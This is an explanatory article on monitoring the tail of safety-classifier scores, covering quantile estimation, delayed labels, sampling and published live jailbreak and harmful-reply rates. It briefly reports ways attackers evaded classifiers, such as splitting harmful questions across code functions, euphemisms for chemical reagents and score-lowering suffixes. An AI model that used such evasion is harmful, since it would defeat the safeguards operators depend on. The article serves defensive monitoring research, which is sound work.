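# Tracking the tail of safety-classifier scores to detect distribution shift and changes in jailbreak rates

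## What are safety scores, and why watch their tail?

A safety classifier is a program that runs alongside a deployed language model and gives each conversation a safety score. The score is higher when the conversation is more likely to be harmful, such as a request for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a company's network. Operators mainly use the scores to block replies above some threshold, or to pass those conversations to a stricter check or a weaker model. A busy service produces many scores, so operators can also use them to track how use of the model changes over time.

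One way to use that record is to track its tail, the small share of conversations with the highest scores. Harmful conversations are rare, and a classifier that works gives most of them scores in this tail. If the score that only one conversation in a thousand exceeds starts to rise, jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to produce output it should refuse, may have become more common. Or users may have found a new, harmless use for the model that happens to score high. No operator has published an account of monitoring the tail of safety scores this way, so the case for and against it has to come from two separate literatures, one on safety classifiers and one on tracking statistics in changing data streams.

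### Where a score comes from

An input classifier scores the prompt given to a model, and an output classifier scores the model's reply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers around the company's model Claude Fable 5 as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a potentially harmful task and when the model produces a harmful output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers beat input classifiers by scattering a harmful question over several functions in a codebase and telling the model to reassemble it. They beat output classifiers by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt that led to it. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, found 13 serious vulnerabilities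 in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Because the second count is so small, the ratio between the two rates is only a rough estimate.

A safety score can come from a separate model. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that labels text by writing "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (the unit of text a language model reads and writes). *TWGuard* (2026), a study of such guard models in local linguistic settings, turns the probability of that first token into a score.

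The alternative is a probe, a very small classifier whose inputs are the monitored model's own activations, the internal numbers that the model computes anyway while it processes the text. The simplest kind of probe scores each token by multiplying each activation by a learned weight and adding up the products and a constant. Probes need little extra computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion. Probes can also perform nearly as well as separate classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that a probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. Retraining only the main model's last layer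 did slightly better than a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size. However, nobody had yet attacked either design directly, and attackers who know which defense they face usually do better.

The scores of a conversation's tokens have to be combined into one score, and the way they are combined matters a good deal. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting cyberattack requests. Their work informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average, while one that took the highest value of a running average missed under 2%.

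Probabilities near 1 are hard to tell apart: 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost alike. Engineers therefore often use log-odds (also called logits), ln(p/(1 − p)), which turn those two values into 4.6 and 9.2. For instance, the production system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues adds 0.55 times the probe's log-odds to 0.45 times a separate classifier's.

### Quantiles and exceedances

Suppose ten conversations have the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6, 2.3 and 7.5. Their distribution function F(x) gives the share of scores at or below x, so F(1.2) = 0.7. Conversely, the quantile at level τ is the smallest score x for which F(x) ≥ τ, so the 0.5 quantile, or median, is 0.7 and the 0.9 quantile is 2.3. Only the conversation that scored 7.5 lies above the 0.9 quantile, so it is the only exceedance at this level and makes up the whole tail.

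If the top score rises from 7.5 to 9.5, the 0.9 quantile stays at 2.3, because it depends on how many scores lie above it, not on how far above they lie. If instead the top score stays at 7.5 and the 0.7 becomes an 8.0, two of the ten scores are high. The 0.9 quantile then rises from 2.3 to 7.5, while the median rises only from 0.7 to 0.9.

With a fixed blocking threshold, the share of conversations scoring above it can change, whereas tracking a quantile means fixing that share and watching the score change. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their system in the background on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, which puts its threshold near the 0.945 quantile of the probe's scores. The whole system had a flag rate of 0.05%. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered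 in somewhat less than 5% of sessions, because it had tuned them to catch harmless requests too. These rates depend heavily on where the operator set the threshold, and neither is a rate of harm, which can only be measured with labels.

### Late labels and silent failure

A label is a judgment of whether a conversation was actually harmful, made by reading the conversation or by running a slower and better check. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, describe the same difficulty of getting labels in other fields. A bank learns that a payment was fraudulent weeks afterwards, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. An operator whose reviewers read only flagged conversations has the reverse of the lender's problem, because harmful conversations with low scores never get a label.

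Until labels arrive, it is hard to tell a failing classifier from a sound one. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no error signal, and that periodic checks may find it only after days or weeks. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how label delays affect an alarm on a mental health classifier. The alarm was set to fire when precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, fell by more than 5%. It fired shortly after the decline began when labels were instant, but with realistic delays of months to years it never fired before the simulation ended. Tests on the three most influential input features, which need no labels, also found no shift. Other monitors that work without labels, including tail monitors, may miss a decline in the same way.

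Labels for harmful conversations are even scarcer because such conversations are rare. If a share p of conversations is harmful, a random sample of W conversations contains no harmful ones with probability (1 − p)^W, a formula that Prati and de Faria use for rare classes in general. With p at 0.02%, a sample of 10,000 has a 13.5% chance of containing none, and an operator must label about 23,000 conversations to be 99% sure of finding at least one. A window of consecutive conversations is more likely to contain none if the harmful ones arrive in bursts. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, a class made up about 8% of the stream but arrived in bursts, and 57.6% of the 60-item windows contained none of it, compared with under 1% if arrivals had been steady. Safety scores, by contrast, are available for every conversation as soon as it ends.

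### An invented service

In this invented example, a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day. Scores are log-odds, shifted by a constant so that they start at 0. A harmless conversation scores above x with probability e^(−x), for any x ≥ 0. The harmful share π, which here counts attempts as well as successes, is 0.02%, or 200 conversations a day. Of these, 80% score above 9, and the rest have the same score distribution as harmless conversations.

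For any x up to 9, the share of all conversations that score above x is then

0.00016 + 0.99984 · e^(−x).

The first term stands for the 160 harmful conversations with high scores, and the second for all other conversations. Setting the sum equal to 0.001 gives e^(−x) ≈ 0.00084, so the 0.999 quantile is about 7.08. A thousand conversations a day score above it, 160 of them harmful and 840 harmless. Without any harmful conversations, the quantile would be 6.91.

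Work on a related problem gives some support for the exponential shape. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) scored prompts by how readily they draw a forbidden answer out of a model. They assumed that, at high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls linearly with the score, as it does for e^(−x), and fitted a line to the ten highest scores. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. But their scores measure a prompt's effect on the model, so a classifier's scores may well have a tail of a different shape.

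Now suppose the harmful share doubles to 0.04%, and the harmful conversations with high scores average 10. The mean of all scores rises from 1.0014 to 1.0029. Chance alone moves a day's mean by about 0.001, so the doubling is hard to detect, and even a slight change in what the harmless majority writes would hide it. The 0.999 quantile rises from 7.08 to 7.29, while chance moves it by only about 0.04 from one day to the next. The quantile responds more clearly because the 160 additional high scores join a tail of a thousand, whereas the mean averages them over a million.

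Tests that compare whole distributions, like the mean, barely respond when a small share of traffic changes. Leong monitored classifiers with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between the distribution functions of recent scores and stored reference scores. If harmful conversations replace a further 0.02% of traffic, that gap can grow by at most 0.0002. In Leong's simulation of steady low-rate attacks, with windows of 100 scores, shifted prompts had to make up about 20% of traffic before the monitor detected them four times in five.

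### Sources of drift

Drift is any change over time in the distribution of scores, whether or not the change is harmless. A tail that responds to a few hundred harmful conversations will also respond to a few hundred unusual but harmless ones. Prati and de Faria divide drift into the three standard types: covariate shift, where the inputs change; prior shift, where the share of a class changes; and concept drift, where the correct label for the same input changes.

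New kinds of harmless use are covariate shift, and they can greatly increase false alarms. Kramár and colleagues padded harmless coding requests with whole code repositories, to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The linear probe that takes the highest running average wrongly flagged 13.55% of these long requests, up from 1.01% of short ones, since a maximum over more tokens has more chances to be high. The rate for the probe that the team selected for further work rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%. Better design therefore removes most of the increase, but an operator whose users start pasting in entire codebases should still expect some. Variety alone can also increase false alarms. The false alarm rate of Leong's monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on harmless traffic from five sources, including code and creative writing.

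An increase in familiar kinds of attack is prior shift, which is the change an operator hopes to catch. New kinds fit that description less neatly. Those in Leong's tests range from paraphrases and Singlish to machine-optimised suffixes that lower a classifier's score, and an attack that lowers its own score may leave the tail unchanged.

A new version of the classifier changes the scores even if users behave as before, and the standard division has no proper category for this. For example, in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. In August, the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology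 "fallbacks", where a less capable model takes over the reply, by about 85% in testing. More changes are likely, since Anthropic warns that its cyber classifiers may change in response to feedback.

If the tail falls off like e^(−x), cutting the number of conversations above a fixed threshold by 85% is equivalent to lowering every score by 1.9. As a rough comparison, doubling the harmful share in the invented service moved the 0.999 quantile by 0.21.

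Probes are also vulnerable to updates of the main model, which change the activations they depend on. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates by adding noise to a model's internal representations. Noise of about 2% reduced a toxicity classifier to chance performance, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Random noise is a crude stand-in for a real update, which could do more or less damage. An operator knows when it releases each new version and can restart its comparison then, but it can't do this for a change among its users.

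## How are harmful-output rates measured in deployment?

An operator can estimate the rate of harmful outputs by reading a random sample of conversations, reading a sample that favors high scores, or counting the conversations above a score threshold and correcting the count for the classifier's mistakes. These methods are needed because a change in the tail of the scores doesn't by itself show whether the rate has changed. A tail monitor is only worth running if it adds something to them, such as speed or a lower cost.

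### Attempts, flags, blocks and successes

Published rates are easy to confuse because they count different events. An attempt occurs when a user tries to get harmful output from the model, and it succeeds if the user gets that output. A conversation is flagged if it scores above some threshold, and blocked if the system then acts on the flag. The jailbreak rate counts only successful attempts.

Flags miss some misuse attempts and also catch harmless conversations. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes tests of commercial detectors in early 2025 on harmful and harmless questions, asked either directly or inside a jailbreak template. Most of the detectors reacted more to the template than to the question, even flagging a templated request for a hot chocolate recipe. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the direct harmful questions in some highly dangerous categories, such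 as malware. General language models were better detectors, but they often answered questions they had classed as harmful themselves, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and over 50% for Mistral Large. Current models may well be more consistent.

Fable 5's cyber classifiers block some probably harmless requests by design. Anthropic calls these requests a "safety margin" and made it larger for this model than for earlier ones. The margin often includes even low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

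Measuring a jailbreak rate also requires defining a successful jailbreak. In their red-teaming, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria on a grading rubric as the reply of a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got such replies to more than five of eight target questions. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4 and depends partly on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing tools can't. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it rates 0 today because every scanner detects it. If an operator counts only severe jailbreaks, its measured rate could therefore fall as other tools improve, even if its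 model's outputs stay the same.

### Reading a random sample

The simplest method is to read a random sample of conversations. The harmful share of the sample estimates the harmful share of all traffic, without any assumption about the classifier.

In the invented service, however, only 0.02% of conversations are harmful, so reviewers who read 1,000 a day find 0.2 harmful ones on average and none on 82% of days. After a day with none, the operator can conclude only that the harmful share is probably below 0.3%, because at 0.3% a sample of 1,000 would still contain no harmful conversations about 5% of the time. That bound is fifteen times the true share. If the true share doubled, reviewers would still find nothing on 67% of days. In a month they would find about six harmful conversations, or twelve after a doubling, but chance alone typically moves a count of six by two or three, so the operator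 would probably learn of the doubling weeks late.

A language model can read far more conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) used GPT-5 Thinking to grade replies in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) calculates that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case if the true rate is about 0.003%.

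A single case can show that a problem exists, but it can't establish how common the problem is. In their audit for new kinds of misbehavior, Williams and colleagues therefore relied only on kinds that appeared at least ten times. They assumed that the audit would notice any such kind and that there were at most ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, they could use about 700,000 conversations to rule out new kinds with a true rate above roughly 0.003%. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain 20 cases on average, and only about one sample in 200 would contain fewer than ten.

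The 700,000 conversations covered two weeks, or 50,000 a day. If the invented service graded that many, a perfect grader would find about ten harmful conversations a day, and twenty if the harmful rate doubled, so the change would show within a few days. Model review on this scale is a serious alternative to a tail monitor. The monitor's main advantage would be lower cost, since every conversation already has a score, while grading requires running a large reasoning model on tens of thousands of conversations a day.

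Graders also make mistakes, which matter more when harm is rare. If the grader in the invented service wrongly labels one in 10,000 harmless conversations as harmful, it adds five false cases a day to the ten real ones. Even experts disagree about labels. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians judging serious mental health conversations agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. They would presumably disagree less about ordinary conversations.

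A model grader can also make systematic errors. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of chatbot replies that may put users at psychological risk, found that a language model grader flagged 26.7% of the replies in one dataset for claiming to have a physical body, while smaller trained classifiers flagged fewer. The grader may have counted stage directions in role-play as literal claims, but the classifiers' training data contained no role-play, so they may also have missed cases.

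A random sample represents only the traffic it comes from. Williams and colleagues sampled users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the developer API, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. Someone planning serious harm has good reason to avoid leaving a record, so the excluded traffic could easily contain a higher share of harmful content.

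### Reading more of the high scores

Reviewers can find more harm for the same effort if they read high-scoring conversations more often. To keep the estimate unbiased, the operator has to record each conversation's chance of review and weight the results accordingly:

estimated harmful share = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ/qᵢ

Here N is the number of all conversations, and the sum runs over the reviewed ones. The label yᵢ is 1 if conversation i is harmful and 0 if not, and qᵢ is the probability that the operator would choose it for review. A harmful conversation that had a one in a hundred chance of review counts as a hundred, because on average 99 others like it went unreviewed.

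Suppose the reviewers of the invented service still read 1,000 conversations a day, but now include all 283 that score above 9 and find the 160 harmful ones among them. They draw the other 717 at random from the remaining 999,717 conversations, which include 40 harmful ones. On most days this sample contains no harmful conversation, and the estimate is 160. About one day in 35 it contains one, which counts as 1,394 harmful conversations and raises the estimate to 1,554. Over many days, the estimates average 200, which is the true number.

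Averaged over a month, the typical error is about 43 harmful conversations a day, compared with 82 for random review. The improvement is modest because the 40 harmful conversations with low scores cause nearly all of the remaining error. In this example, their scores look just like those of harmless conversations, so no score-based sampling scheme can find them any faster.

Reading the flagged conversations works very well for detecting changes above the threshold. If the harmful share doubles, the daily count of harmful conversations rises from 160 to 320 in a single day, while chance moves it by only about 13. A tail monitor can't detect the change as clearly because it doesn't identify which high-scoring conversations are harmful. But it requires no reading, whereas reading the 283 flagged conversations takes about 14 hours a day at three minutes each.

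*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) applied the same idea to GitHub comments. A language model labeled conversations as toxic or non-toxic, and a second program flagged conversations whose labels were likely wrong. The researchers then checked 5,000 of the 122,883 unflagged conversations. They deliberately included 200 that the model had labeled toxic, of which seven were not. Of the 4,800 labeled non-toxic, four were toxic.

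That makes 11 errors in 5,000, or 0.22%, but the study estimates an error rate of 0.105% among all unflagged conversations. The estimate is lower because of weighting. Conversations labeled toxic made up 4% of the sample but, as the two figures imply, only about 0.6% of the unflagged conversations. The four missed toxic conversations represent about 100 in the full set, with a range of about 28 to 260 based on the study's 95% confidence interval.

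The formula fails if some conversations have no chance of review, as when reviewers read only flagged ones. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* likewise reports that, without a representative sample of all responses, the researchers could estimate neither how common the risky replies were nor what share of them their detectors caught.

An operator cannot count classifier flags afterwards if logging was off, as happened in a lapse at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges there. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored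 conversations. Staff then read 62 that it had marked as high-risk and that did not come from red-teamers, and found no misuse that had given an attacker usable help.

This is good evidence about the 62 conversations, and it makes blatant misuse elsewhere less likely, but it does not measure what the scan missed. Even if staff had also read 3,000 random exchanges and found nothing harmful, they could only have concluded that the harmful share was below about 0.1%, or 133,000 of the 133 million exchanges.

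### Correcting the flag rate

An operator that knows how often its classifier errs can estimate the harmful share without reading anything new. The true positive rate is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Flags come from both groups:

flag rate = π · true positive rate + (1 − π) · false positive rate

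Solving for the harmful share π gives a formula that epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect medical tests:

π = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

With a threshold of 9, the invented service flags 283 conversations per million. Its false positive rate is e^(−9), or 123 per million, and its true positive rate is 80%. The formula gives (0.000283 − 0.000123) / (0.8 − 0.000123) = 0.0002, or 0.02%, which is the correct rate.

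The estimate is only as accurate as the two error rates used to compute it, and both drift. Suppose the harmful share stays at 0.02% but harmless use changes so that harmless conversations score 0.2 higher. The flag rate rises to 311 per million, and an operator who still uses the old error rates estimates a harmful share of 0.023%. If instead attackers adapt and the true positive rate falls to 60%, the estimate drops to 0.015%, a quarter below the true share.

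Retraining the classifier can cause much larger errors. If an update like the one Anthropic made to its biology classifier removed 85% of the invented service's false positives and left its true positives unchanged, an operator using the old error rates would estimate a harmful share of 0.007%, about a third of the true value. The operator would need to measure the new false positive rate before using the formula again.

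Measuring the false-positive rate takes a lot of labeling. Reviewers in the invented service would have to label about 810,000 harmless conversations to find a hundred false positives, enough to determine the rate to within about 10%. A rate measured on another dataset isn't a reliable substitute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the thresholds of two of their systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. On live traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

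If reviewers read the flagged conversations, the harmful-output rate can be estimated without knowing the false positive rate. In the invented service, they would find that 57% of the flagged conversations are harmful. Multiplying the flag rate by this share and dividing by the true positive rate again gives a harmful-output rate of 0.02%. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, simple classifiers flagged many more replies in one collection of delusion-related conversations than in another. The difference was much smaller when a language model had to confirm each flag, so many of the additional flags were probably false.

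The true positive rate still has to be estimated. Red-team data can provide an estimate, but professional attackers working for a bounty may behave quite differently from ordinary users. The detectors in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* caught nearly everything or nothing depending on how a question was phrased, so their true positive rate on live traffic would depend on the mix of phrasings at the time.

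### Rates from live traffic

Developers have published several rates from live traffic, but the rates differ in what they count and in what they divide by.

| Source | What it counts | Rate | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Queries flagged by the newest system | 0.05% of queries | December 2025 | System run in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
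| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Queries refused by three earlier systems | 0.036% to 0.073% of queries | First week after each deployment | Count of the classifiers' own decisions |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 safeguards triggering | Under 5% of sessions | Around launch, June 2026 | Average; no further method given |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages | Around October 2025 | "Initial analysis" |
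| OpenAI | Signs of suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.05% of messages | Around October 2025 | "Initial analysis" |
| Williams and colleagues | Disallowed replies by GPT-5.4 Thinking, by category | 0.004% to 0.11% of assistant turns | 12 to 26 March 2026 | Model grading of about 700,000 conversations |

The choice of denominator can change a rate several times over. For psychosis or mania, OpenAI's rate per weekly user is seven times its rate per message, since a user who shows signs in one message has usually sent many others. OpenAI's rates cover what users write. For harmful replies from the model, it gives only relative changes, such as a 65% fall in replies about self-harm and suicide that do not fully comply with its rules. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods and users change.

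The figures from Williams and colleagues come closest to a jailbreak rate because they count replies the model should not have given. Per 100,000 assistant turns, GPT-5.4 Thinking produced 110.2 with disallowed sexual content, 39.0 with hate, 15.9 that helped with violent wrongdoing, 11.4 that helped with non-violent wrongdoing and 3.7 with unsafe assistance on self-harm. The grader assessed only the last reply in each sampled conversation and did not record whether the user had tried to get around a safeguard. These are also uncorrected flag rates, although they come from a slow, careful grader rather than a fast classifier. If the grader wrongly flagged 4 harmless replies in 100,000, those errors could account for the whole self-harm figure.

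The rates also change a lot over time. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, hate rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 and extremism from 0.8 to 4.6, while help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9. Typical week-to-week variation within a single model was larger than the typical change between models. OpenAI adjusts system prompts and other settings while a model is in use, so users did not necessarily cause this variation.

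To separate the effect of users from that of the model, Williams and colleagues took real conversations up to a user's message and had a different model write the next reply. They compared GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's period with its replies to conversations from its own period, and the rate of bad replies differed by at most about 2.5-fold in any category. This is a rough estimate of how much a change in users' conversations alone can move that rate over a few months.

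Outsiders can use the same method to roughly estimate live rates. Sheahan and Carroll had OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and 95% of the resulting rates were within a factor of about eleven of the live ones. The errors were much larger for misbehavior most connected with tool use and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. Outsiders can use such estimates to distinguish rare problems from common ones, but the estimates are too rough to detect a doubling in a rate.

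The error rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, usually don't measure how often models fail in real traffic. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on deliberately difficult conversations and warns in the system card that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also compares models on challenging requests. Such tests are also a poor guide to changes in live rates. Williams and colleagues examined 13 large changes and found that scores on the difficult prompts predicted the right direction for seven, about as often as guessing would, while their own method did so for 12. For extremism, none of the models failed on the difficult prompts, although the live rate rose more than fivefold.

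Even less data is available on the harms that safety classifiers such as Anthropic's mainly target. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the share of live conversations in which a jailbreak for biological weapons or cyberattacks succeeds. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 red-teaming attempts against their newest system, but that rate depends on how hard the red-teamers tried and doesn't measure how often real users succeed. Anthropic also publishes the number of reports it makes to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material (15,079 in the first half of 2026), but this number can grow simply because the service has more users. To check a tail monitor against known changes in the jailbreak rate, an operator would therefore have to measure those changes itself.

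## How can a quantile be followed in a stream that keeps changing?

An operator can follow a quantile by storing recent scores and recomputing it, or by keeping a single estimate and moving it slightly after each new score. Storing the scores is simpler and works well for one large service. A moving estimate needs almost no memory, so it suits an operator who follows many streams at once, such as a separate stream for each customer.

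### Sliding windows

A sliding window holds the W most recent scores. Each new score replaces the oldest one, and the operator reads the quantile off the sorted list. A window of a million scores has a thousand above the 0.999 quantile and takes about 4 megabytes at four bytes per score. In the invented service, only about 6,900 conversations in a million score above 5, so the operator can store just those scores and count the rest, as long as the quantile stays above 5. Memory becomes a constraint only with very many streams. *Frugal Streaming for Estimating Quantiles* (Ma, Muthukrishnan and Sandler, 2014) addresses this case, with the example of social networks that track a statistic for each of several hundred million users.

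The length of the window is harder to choose. An hour of the invented service's traffic contains only about 42 scores above the 0.999 quantile, so chance alone moves the hourly quantile by about 0.18, nearly as much as the 0.21 that a doubling of the harmful share would. With a one-day window, chance moves the quantile by only 0.04, but twelve hours after the harmful share doubles, half the window still consists of scores from before the change, and the quantile has moved only about half as far as it eventually will.

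Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*, put this trade-off into a formula. They measure error as the difference between τ and the share of current scores that really lie below the estimate. Suppose the distribution function changes by at most Δ from one score to the next. For a window of k scores, the error is then at most of the order of

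kΔ + √(τ(1 − τ)/k) + 1/k,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the error from outdated scores, which grows with the window, and the other two are chance error, which shrinks. The best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), and the error at that length to Δ^(1/3). If drift becomes eight times slower, the best window is four times longer and the error halves.

Operators don't know Δ, so Han and colleagues choose the window from the data. For each candidate length, their method computes the window's quantile and the share of scores below that quantile in each shorter, more recent window. If that share differs from τ by more than chance would explain, the older scores are probably out of date, and the method penalizes the longer window. It then picks the length with the smallest sum of penalty and chance error.

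The tests tracked the 90% quantile. In a simulated stream that never changed, the method's error was 0.50 percentage points, against 0.48 for the longest fixed window. When the stream changed often, its error was 3.28 points, against 7.24 for the longest window and 2.81 for the best fixed window, which nobody could have picked in advance. On sixteen years of apartment sales in Dubai, its error was again close to that of the best fixed window.

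An estimate that is off by three percentage points would be useless at the 0.999 level, where the whole tail is a tenth of a point. A busy service has far more scores per period than the few in those tests, but the method is conservative and would still adapt slowly. With the constants in the published proof and a month of history, it would pool at least a week of the invented service's scores on the first day after the harmful share doubled. Han and colleagues used smaller constants in their experiments, and an operator would have to do the same.

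### Why standard summaries don't forget

Database engineers have long used compact summaries, often called sketches, to estimate quantiles without storing all the data. The Greenwald–Khanna summary keeps some of the values, with bounds on the rank of each. The q-digest counts the values in each of a set of ranges and merges ranges that hold few. The P² algorithm keeps five markers and moves them as the counts change.

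All of these methods describe the whole stream since it began. *Quantile Tracking in Dynamically Varying Data Streams* (Hammer, Yazidi and Rue, 2019) distinguishes that task from tracking, which estimates the quantile of the current distribution, and notes that stored summaries become outdated when the distribution changes. Suppose the harmful share in the invented service doubles on day 100, after 99 unchanged days. By the end of that day, the 0.999 quantile of the whole history has risen by about 0.002, while the 0.999 quantile for that day alone has risen by 0.21.

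Even some methods designed for changing streams estimate a quantile of the entire history. *The Adaptable Buffer Algorithm for High Quantile Estimation in Non-Stationary Data Streams* (Arandjelović, Pham and Venkatesh, 2015) describes an algorithm that copes with sudden changes in the data, but older data still count towards its estimate. It was used to estimate quantiles as high as 0.9995 in data from surveillance cameras. On the hardest of the three streams tested, it stored 100 values and estimated the 0.999 quantile with an average error of 1.6%, compared with 368.6% for a rival histogram.

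An operator who already uses a quantile summary can drop old scores by starting a new summary every hour and merging the latest 24, which the q-digest allows. The accuracy setting needs care because these summaries usually guarantee the rank of the answer only to within a set share of the data. If that share is 1%, a request for the 0.999 quantile may return anything from the 0.989 quantile to the maximum.

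### Moving a single estimate

The basic tracker stores only its current estimate θ. It is derived from the pinball loss, also called the quantile loss, which measures how badly an estimate fits a score x. The loss is τ(x − θ) if the score is above the estimate and (1 − τ)(θ − x) otherwise. At τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for a score 1 above the estimate and 0.1 for a score 1 below it.

The average loss is lowest at the quantile. To see why, raise θ by a small amount d. Each score above θ then costs τd less, and each score below it costs (1 − τ)d more. A share F(θ) of the scores lies below, so the average loss changes by

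d · [(1 − τ)F(θ) − τ(1 − F(θ))] = d · (F(θ) − τ).

Raising the estimate θ therefore lowers the loss while less than a share τ of the scores lies below it, and raises the loss once more than τ does. The loss is smallest where F(θ) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile.

Gradient descent is the general technique of moving an estimate step by step in the direction that reduces a loss. Applied to the pinball loss one score at a time, it gives a very simple rule:

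- if the new score is above θ, add ητ;
- otherwise, subtract η(1 − τ).

The average move is η(τ − F(θ)), so the estimate tends to rise when it is below the quantile and fall when it is above. In the following run, the estimate starts at 2.00, with τ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, so it moves up by 0.09 or down by 0.01 at each step.

| Score | Above the estimate? | Move | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | No | −0.01 | 1.99 |
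| 0.4 | No | −0.01 | 1.98 |
| 2.6 | Yes | +0.09 | 2.07 |
| 0.9 | No | −0.01 | 2.06 |
| 3.1 | Yes | +0.09 | 2.15 |
| 1.7 | No | −0.01 | 2.14 |

Two of the six scores were above the estimate, more than the expected one in ten, so the estimate rose. It would have risen by the same amount if the score of 3.1 had been 31, because the rule uses only whether a score is above or below the estimate.

At τ = 0.999, each conversation that scores above the estimate raises it by 0.999η, and each of the rest lowers it by 0.001η. The estimate can rise quickly but falls slowly. If η is 0.01 and a new version of the classifier lowers every score by 1.9, the tracker needs at least 190,000 conversations, or four and a half hours of the invented service's traffic, to catch up. After a planned update, an operator would do better to restart the tracker from a fresh window of scores.

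Many older versions of this algorithm shrink the step as data accumulate, so the estimate settles on a fixed value but gradually stops responding to change. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *Central Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent Quantile Estimators* that with a constant step, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the quantile in a stable pattern, and that for small steps the fluctuations follow a bell curve. Their proof assumes independent scores from a distribution that never changes, so it covers how the tracker behaves between changes but not how well it follows them.

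*Finite-Sample Distribution Theory and Efficient Large-Scale Inference for Online Quantile Regression* (2026) also keeps the step constant within a run, mainly because this suits very large datasets and can remove the error from a bad starting value sooner. Quantile regression lets the quantile depend on other variables. For example, an operator could estimate separate tails for long and short conversations, so that a shift toward longer ones would not by itself look like a change in the tail.

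### Other update rules

Several trackers use the same idea but move the estimate by different amounts. Here x is the new score, and λ is a constant with the same role as η.

| Tracker | If the score is above θ | If the score is below θ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant step | Add ητ | Subtract η(1 − τ) |
| Frugal | Add 1 unit, with probability τ | Subtract 1 unit, with probability 1 − τ |
| DUMIQE | Add λτθ | Subtract λ(1 − τ)θ |
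| Exponentially weighted | Add λa(x − θ) | Subtract λ(1 − a)(θ − x) |

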